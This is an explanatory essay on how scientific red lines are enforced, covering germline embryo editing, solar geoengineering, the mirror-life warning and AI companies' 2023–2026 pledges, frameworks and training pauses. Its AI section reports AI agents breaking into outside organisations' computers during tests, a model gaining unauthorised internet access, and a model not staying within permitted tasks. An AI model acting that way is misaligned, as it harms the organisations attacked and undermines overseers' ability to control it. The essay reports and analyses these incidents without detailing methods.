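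Once a red line is drawn, somebody has to enforce it. Funders can refuse to pay before the work starts and suppliers can refuse to sell materials during it, but journals can only refuse to publish it afterwards. Funders have the most power when the work is very expensive, and much less over a scientist who can do it in an ordinary laboratory and pay some of the bills himself, as He Jiankui did.

### The 2015 statement on embryo editing

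*Germline editing* changes the genes of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations can inherit. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers developed the gene-editing method CRISPR. In October 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee advised against germline editing, arguing that it could "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). The committee wanted a moratorium at least until the procedures had proved safe and effective, according to a later UNESCO statement reposted by the science-policy blog CSSP-JNU (2018).

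That December, the science academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, chaired it. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research on embryos that would not be implanted.

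This line was clear, because researchers were allowed to edit an embryo but not to put it in a womb. The conditions for lifting the restriction were much less clear, since nobody was responsible for deciding what counted as a consensus or whether one existed. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, after more safety research and under strict oversight. It asked for continuing public involvement, but no longer for a consensus first. A scientist who wanted to go ahead could take this as a sign that the restriction was being relaxed.

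### He Jiankui and the norm after him

In November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so editing exposed the girls to risks for very little medical benefit. The edits did not match the natural mutation that He Jiankui had meant to copy, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene. A third edited child was born in 2019.

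Days after news broke of He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment, a journal published ethical principles he had co-written for such work. The journal later retracted them. He Jiankui seems to have thought his experiment was ethical, as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse.

The norm failed partly because people who knew about the plan kept quiet. Several American scientists had heard what He Jiankui intended, and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months before the birth, the Associated Press later reported. Mello told him privately that he disapproved, but none of the scientists raised a public alarm. A community norm relies on colleagues to report violations, but a scientist who hears something in confidence may not know whom to tell, or may assume that someone else will act.

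He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019, and no scientific journal published his account of the experiment. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003 but set no penalties. Since March 2021, the criminal law has made it punishable by up to seven years in prison.

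The scandal therefore strengthened the rule in China but showed that the voluntary version was weak. It also divided the scientists who wanted restraint. In March 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists, including Paul Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, asked governments to declare a moratorium of perhaps five years. Other scientists preferred to list the conditions under which a first trial might be acceptable, as an international commission did in 2020. Critics feared that such a list would encourage people to try to meet the conditions.

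Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since 2019. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that year that he wanted to create a gene-edited baby, but his country's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Fear of prison may have deterred others, but few people had a strong reason to try, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have doctors test their embryos and implant an unaffected one.

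Investors began to test the norm in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing from backers including Sam Altman and the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong, according to the Wall Street Journal. Preventive said it would not try to produce a child unless research showed that editing was safe. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also set out to edit embryos to prevent disease. In May 2025, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They had a stake in this because another scandal could damage public trust in their treatments for existing patients.

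The 2015 norm permitted laboratory research, so neither company had to break it to start work. They could not lawfully move on to clinical trials in the United States, because since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering them. But the laboratory research makes clinical use easier, and a company could attempt that in a country with looser laws.

### The taboo on solar geoengineering

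The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, to reflect some sunlight back into space. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study for AI Impacts, which mainly studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger estimated the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year, so the restraint is surprising on these figures.

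The figures depend on Heninger's judgement that the risks of solar geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. Other scientists, quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), are less confident. They say the same injection of particles could cool the planet by less than 1°C or by as much as 3°C after ten years. This uncertainty gives governments a good reason to wait, even if the average result looks attractive.

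For decades, climate scientists hardly published on geoengineering. AI Impacts counts one or two papers a year before 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research, and more than 50 a year by 2009. Crutzen broke the taboo by arguing openly that colleagues should study the subject. His prestige made it respectable, and many of them then did so. By contrast, He Jiankui acted in secret and presented his colleagues with a result they condemned.

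As research grew, scientists tried to replace the taboo with rules. In 2009, British academics proposed the Oxford Principles, under which governments would regulate geoengineering as a public good, the public would take part in decisions, researchers would publish their results, independent experts would assess the effects, and rules would be in place before anyone deployed the technology. The following year, experts met at Asilomar and drew up similar recommendations. Compliance was voluntary. In 2022, more than 60 scholars came much closer to proposing a red line when they asked governments to agree to ban outdoor experiments, refuse public funding and patents, and never deploy solar geoengineering.

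### Who stopped the outdoor experiments

Three well-known experiments ended early or never took place:

| Experiment | Material | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE, Britain, 2012 | Water, sprayed from a hose attached to a balloon | The organisers cancelled it, citing a lack of rules and a conflict of interest over a patent |
| SCoPEx, planned by Harvard for Sweden in 2021 | Nothing on the first flight, then up to about 2 kg of mineral dust | Saami and environmental groups objected, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay |
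| Cloud brightening in Alameda, California, 2024 | Sea-salt mist | The city council refused to let it continue |

None of these materials posed much danger in such small amounts, and Alameda's own consultants found no measurable health risk from the mist. Critics therefore objected mainly to what the experiments might lead to, rather than to the risk of an accident during them. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that they worried billionaires or single countries would eventually use hazardous technology without public agreement, and that the prospect of a quick remedy would distract governments from cutting emissions.

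Fear of catastrophe played a part, but political opposition determined which experiments stopped. Heninger finds that most climate scientists' opposition to geoengineering discourages public funders, and that small environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous groups, can block individual projects. Some of the opposition is unrelated to climate science. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida did so in 2025, amid false claims that aircraft were already spraying the public with chemicals.

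Much of this restraint was involuntary. The Harvard team wanted to fly its balloon, and the Alameda researchers wanted to continue. They lost permission or support because they had chosen to work openly, consult outsiders and accept the answer. Less cautious people were much harder to stop. In April 2022 Luke Iseman's start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The quantities were too small to affect the climate. The company had not asked Mexico for permission. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, but Make Sunsets kept launching balloons in the United States and selling "cooling credits".

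The same thing had happened with ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients to seawater so that plankton absorb carbon dioxide. Global Issues' *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010) reported that in 2008 advice from a United Nations biodiversity body led to a "de facto" global ban on the practice. In 2012 the American businessman Russ George and a local company nevertheless put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off western Canada.

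Heninger argues that countries have not deployed solar geoengineering because nobody has done the outdoor experiments that would measure its risks. On this view, opponents of small experiments also prevented deployment. But the scientists in CleanTechnica's article think ordinary variation in weather and ocean currents would hide the effects of any small, safe experiment. If they are right, SPICE and SCoPEx would have answered few of the questions that matter to a government considering deployment, so stopping them did less to prevent deployment than Heninger supposes.

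There may also have been little incentive to pursue these technologies. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a colleague of Heninger's says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance is uncertainty about who would capture the benefits. A country that pays for geoengineering shares the cooling with everyone but takes all the blame for a drought that follows. Because the cooling would arrive within months or years, a government can also wait until warming gets worse before deciding.

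The taboo on solar geoengineering research may now be weakening. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a shift toward broader inquiry, including small outdoor experiments. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that may include several such experiments. The same year Stardust, an American-Israeli company that hopes to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million.

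### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, and immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports experts' estimates that it will be 10 to 30 years before anyone can.

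Biologists used to find mirror life exciting. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026, MIT Technology Review) quotes one participant, John Glass, as saying that "everybody" thought the idea was cool. Glass also recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. Chemists had briefly warned of the danger in 1992, but hardly anyone had followed up on the warning.

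The concern came from outside the group that wanted to do the work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also funded much of AI safety research, began studying catastrophic biological risks in about 2016 and began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019. Esvelt looked into mirror life and grew worried. In February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror organisms would threaten humanity.

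One member was Kate Adamala, who had shared a 2019 grant to explore mirror-life technologies. She gave up the goal and told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks first. Glass realised that his twenty years of work on synthetic cells might be helping to make a catastrophe possible.

In December 2024 Adamala, Glass and 36 other scientists published their warning in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that mirror bacteria could probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of species. They conceded that their analysis was uncertain, and most of them had been sceptical at first.

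Their proposal closely fits the definition of a red line. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerges that the organisms would not pose extraordinary dangers. Containment would not be enough, because laboratories have accidents and someone else could remove any safeguards built into the organism. They asked funders not to support research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and suggested monitoring purchases of some materials. They wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells.

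### What funders and governments did

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic funders announced that they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. This could be a real obstacle. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that even a concerted effort to speed up the work would cost $500 million to $1 billion, far more than most laboratories could raise without a major funder. They add that many funders would have to make the same promise, or researchers could go to one that had not. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects on the subject, some as recently as 2019.

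Germany's biological safety committee examined the scientists' analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, summarised in its *Mirror Life*, that rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-copying mirror organisms as extraordinarily high. The board proposed a global forum to define red lines well before anyone could cross them.

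The United States went further in July 2026, when the White House issued rules on gain-of-function research that had been due the previous year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government released the policy on 28 July and gave agencies 180 days to explain how they would apply it. The rules are only strongly recommended for institutions without federal funding, though ignoring them could cost an institution future grants. According to the policy, stopping all such work would take a new law.

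Three days later, RAND, an American research organisation, published a longer plan, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot wait for warning signs, because there may be few, and it could already be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so.

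That last recommendation makes sense because a mirror bacterium would endanger the country that made it as well as its rivals. It would be hard to justify for a weapon that gave its owner an advantage. A government that believes the warning has nothing to gain by making a mirror bacterium first, so it does not face a prisoner's dilemma. The danger comes from those who think differently, among whom Kalra and colleagues list people who reject the warning, people who believe they can control the organism, and people who imagine they could use it as a weapon. They also report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, whereas Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no one pursuing mirror bacteria in October 2025. Both statements may be true if the laboratories have since dropped the goal or never started work on it.

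### The scientists who disagree

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror-image amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He says several common antibiotics should still work because they do not depend on the handedness of molecules, and chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than drug-resistant microbes that already exist or could jump from animals to people. Other critics point out that ordinary microbes carry some sugars in both mirror-image forms, and the immune system recognises both.

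Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror organisms will appear soon or do much harm if they do. He ranked them "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, according to Ornes, though he wants more research and discussion. A scientist interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) said he took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making such an organism. This objection is weaker than Perrin's. It is a reason not to panic, but the people who issued the warning agree that the technology is at least a decade away and want rules before it arrives.

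Researchers can test some of Perrin's objections. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, without making anything close to a living mirror cell. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who joined the warning, at first held a view like Perrin's because he knew that the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at how immune cells must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. Even antibiotics that work in patients would be only a partial answer, because nobody can treat every forest and field.

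Even good experiments on molecules could not show how a whole mirror organism would behave in the wild. The only direct test would be to make one, which the red line forbids. The 38 scientists have therefore set a standard of evidence that critics may never meet. This standard is defensible if mirror life has little value and the possible loss is enormous, but harder to defend as the restrictions spread to useful research.

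Both sides have interests at stake. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who opposes a broad moratorium on early research, runs a laboratory that makes mirror-image molecules. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the work that led to the warning and helps fund the non-profit that promotes discussion of it. Because of these interests, it is useful to have the German review and to know that scientists such as Adamala argued against their own research plans.

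### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone accepts that chemists should be able to make mirror molecules. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists who helped host a meeting on the subject in Singapore in September 2026. The UK Government's *Mirror life* reports that a British expert group had already urged a clear distinction between individual mirror components and anything that can copy itself. It is harder to decide what to do about research between the two.

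The main dispute is over mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the machines that make proteins in cells. Adamala would draw the line at making them because she thinks they would bring a mirror organism much closer. Zhu wants to develop them because they might produce useful medicines more efficiently than chemical synthesis can, and he thinks a ribosome is a long way from a living cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made them, but could accept them if researchers never put one into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once someone published the method.

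Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists and a co-founder of a company that explores mirror proteins, argues against placing the line just before the final disaster. If the last permitted step leaves a competent laboratory five years from a mirror organism, governments have a reasonable chance of noticing an attempt and stopping it, but with only six months left, a single secret project could finish before anyone responds. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore calls for a gap so wide that malicious groups could never cross it without earlier, legitimate research, even if useful work has to stop too.

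A wide gap would have greater drawbacks and attract more opposition. Fady suggests starting with a global moratorium on research explicitly meant to lead to mirror cells. This should be easy to agree on because few scientists would lose anything, but a laboratory could comply while doing almost identical work for a medical purpose. The Straits Times article proposes stricter scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-copying organism, which would avoid relying on a single line. Somebody would still have to decide when each stage begins, and the careers of the researchers who know most about it may depend on that decision.

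### Whether mirror life shows that restraint works

In two years, the campaign against mirror life has led several scientists to give up a project they had wanted to do and major funders to change their policies. Scientists recognised the danger before anyone could create mirror life, whereas the 2015 summit on embryo editing came after the necessary tools were in many laboratories. Mirror life is good evidence that researchers can persuade one another to abandon an attractive goal with a theoretical argument.

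The absence of mirror life is not yet evidence that the red line against creating it can restrain a determined defector. If nobody could make a mirror organism before the mid-2030s, none would exist in 2026 whether or not the red line could stop anyone. That absence alone gives someone who thought in 2024 that the red line had an even chance of holding no reason to change their estimate.

Giving up mirror life has also required little sacrifice. Adamala and Glass gave up real ambitions, but they could continue other work on synthetic cells. Adamala and colleagues argue that researchers can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so medicine would lose little. No company had a product to withdraw, and no country was relying on mirror life for its defence. An embryo-editing company or a government facing severe heatwaves would have much more to lose by holding back.

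That could change if mirror ribosomes prove profitable or a mirror cell turns out to be the cheapest way to make a valuable drug. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to build mirror life safely and asks the public to trust its containment. Such a company would have a financial reason to reject the warning, and a funder's refusal would not stop it if it used private money in a country without a law against the work. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, written by supporters of the red line, calls scientific self-restraint "not enough" and asks governments to turn it into lasting policy.

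## Pledges and pauses by AI companies

AI companies have much more to lose by holding back than the biologists who gave up mirror life, because they have customers, investors and rivals selling similar products. In 2023 they ignored a public call for a pause. They then made promises to governments and wrote safety rules for themselves. In the summer of 2026, two leading companies paused some training after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

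### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During that time, developers were to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to the pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

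The proposal had an end date, but it did not define the work it covered. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training methods secret, so a rival could not easily tell whether its own next model would be more powerful. The letter also named no one to verify the pause.

No major developer agreed to the pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July.

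In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to the letter's other aim, since companies and governments could have written audit rules without a more capable model to study.

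### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers before release, with outside help, and to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. They also promised to share information about risks and to help people recognise material made by AI. The commitments did not mention pausing, and the government appointed nobody to check them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public, but a promise has to be fairly specific for anyone to prove that a company broke it.

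Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave points for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study probably understates compliance on security, but it still shows that outsiders had no way to confirm one of the main promises.

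At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each company promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a *safety framework*, its own rules on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. Unlike the earlier promises, the commitments also included a promise to stop. Each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set for itself.

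Some signatories were late or published less than they had promised. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final framework in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish its first safety report on the model. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied. Neither company faced a formal penalty.

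### What the safety frameworks require

In most frameworks, a company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has the ability or comes close. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in biology or cyberattacks needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Meta's 2025 framework was stricter as written, since it required the company to stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level.

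Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Following its own rules, it released the model in May 2025 with stronger security and more checks on misuse. The frameworks are meant to allow a release like this as long as the safeguards are ready in time.

The company usually chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. It may invite outside testers, but it decides what they see and whether to act on their findings. It can also change the rules. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to relax some requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

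Lily Stelling and three colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit on acceptable risk or stated which abilities would make them pause development. The study assessed only the written frameworks, so it does not show how carefully the companies acted in practice.

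Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, a small sum for companies that raise tens of billions. A developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Business Standard points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

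### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks, in September 2023. The company said the policy would require it to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. This promise would have applied regardless of what rivals did, even if Anthropic fell behind them by pausing.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

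Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a draft and worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

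Kaplan makes the familiar argument about less careful rivals, and he may be right. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing difficult. In the new version, Anthropic promises to pause mainly when it has little to lose by doing so. Leaders in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues likewise take precautions only in proportion to their lead.

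By June Anthropic had made a conditional offer instead. Tech Trenches says the company would slow down only if every rival did the same, and mocks the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The criticism is fair if at least one rival is certain to refuse. But if each company would prefer to stop as long as the others did, as in a stag hunt, the offer is a sensible first move, provided the companies can check on one another.

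### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Both companies then paused some of their work.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Who verified it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack | Some training of models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's own account | Anthropic also paused some work that summer |
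| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Outside cyber tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's own account | OpenAI also paused some work in August |
| OpenAI, September | A model gained unauthorised internet access | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | OpenAI's own account | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
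| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks | Public release planned for October | No new date announced with the decision | Press reports of internal tests | Anthropic released two models on 9 November |
| Anthropic, November | A higher safety standard, with no incident cited | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's own account | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |

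PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused in August because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, only for models it intended to release. Anthropic described its own summer measures in a post on 31 August.

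Accounts differ on what caused the September pause. Business Standard links it to the model that gained internet access, while the Associated Press links it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

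Companies also delayed products while continuing research, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Meta did with Muse. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the Mythos delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

None of these pauses was a moratorium, because no two companies agreed to stop the same work. The August pauses overlapped, but each company had just had its own incident, so the overlap is weak evidence that one company was following the other. The pauses show that a company may stop expensive work for a few weeks because of a serious accident, even if no law or agreement requires it.

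### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's latest pause was the only one in the table that did not follow an incident, by the company's account. Anthropic postponed *pretraining* from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

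UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller internal research projects during the pause, which will make up for some of the lost time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, including some who had led work on making models more capable. Staff fixed more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently suspended some public releases. The suspension can't have covered every new model, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

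The 14-day wait deals with a different danger, *recursive self-improvement*, which is the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei fears that this could become too fast for people to control. For the first two weeks after training, staff may use a new frontier model for work on alignment and security, but not to make later models more capable. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

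During the wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If a new model would make research 25 per cent faster, researchers who wait 14 days do 14 days' worth of work instead of 17.5. They can make up the difference in 2.8 days once they have the new model. One wait therefore delays research by less than three days, but a company that trains ten such models in succession would lose about four weeks.

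Lifland used a much more detailed model, and he thinks the 14-day wait matters more than the delay to pretraining, which he expects to gain only a few days. If companies kept to the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, he estimates that it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. He estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require would postpone full research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, and a single company's wait would postpone automation by less if its rivals overtook it.

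Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that the company is keeping to the wait. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and that the essay does not promise to publish a record. METR is in a better position to check than anyone was in 2023. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 per cent of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers still depend on METR's judgement.

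Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that investors did not mind the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them.

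### The calls for a common pace

Many employees had asked for a common approach before their companies did. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that AI abilities might advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

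The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Their views differed considerably. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed rules with a way to verify compliance.

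Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. He gave two reasons for urgency: the growing role of AI in building AI, and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
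- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, and to verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a later promise to slow down easier to check but does not slow anything down itself. Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and matched the commitment. Musk also supported the essay.

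By 30 November, Amodei wanted a law requiring the largest developers to assess the risks of each frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set the 60- to 90-day wait and allow an agency to block models that crossed certain levels of ability without matching safeguards, though he gave no figures for those levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits.

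That last essay is stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft allowed only the Department of Commerce to ask a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic promised to revise that part after the draft leaked, but it has not published a bill with the speed limit.

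OpenAI replied to the November essay within hours. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

OpenAI suggested measuring ability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own results, although they are commercially sensitive. But the figure depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into pieces, and Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate it differently. Later stages of training can also make a model much better at tasks without making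 it better at predicting text. Perplexity could therefore miss some of the progress that a limit is meant to control, which may be why OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

The two companies differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants an agency with the power to stop a model. OpenAI asks companies to agree on standards but, as UA.News observes, doesn't explain what would happen to a company that ignored them.

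### The White House accord and the opponents of slowing down

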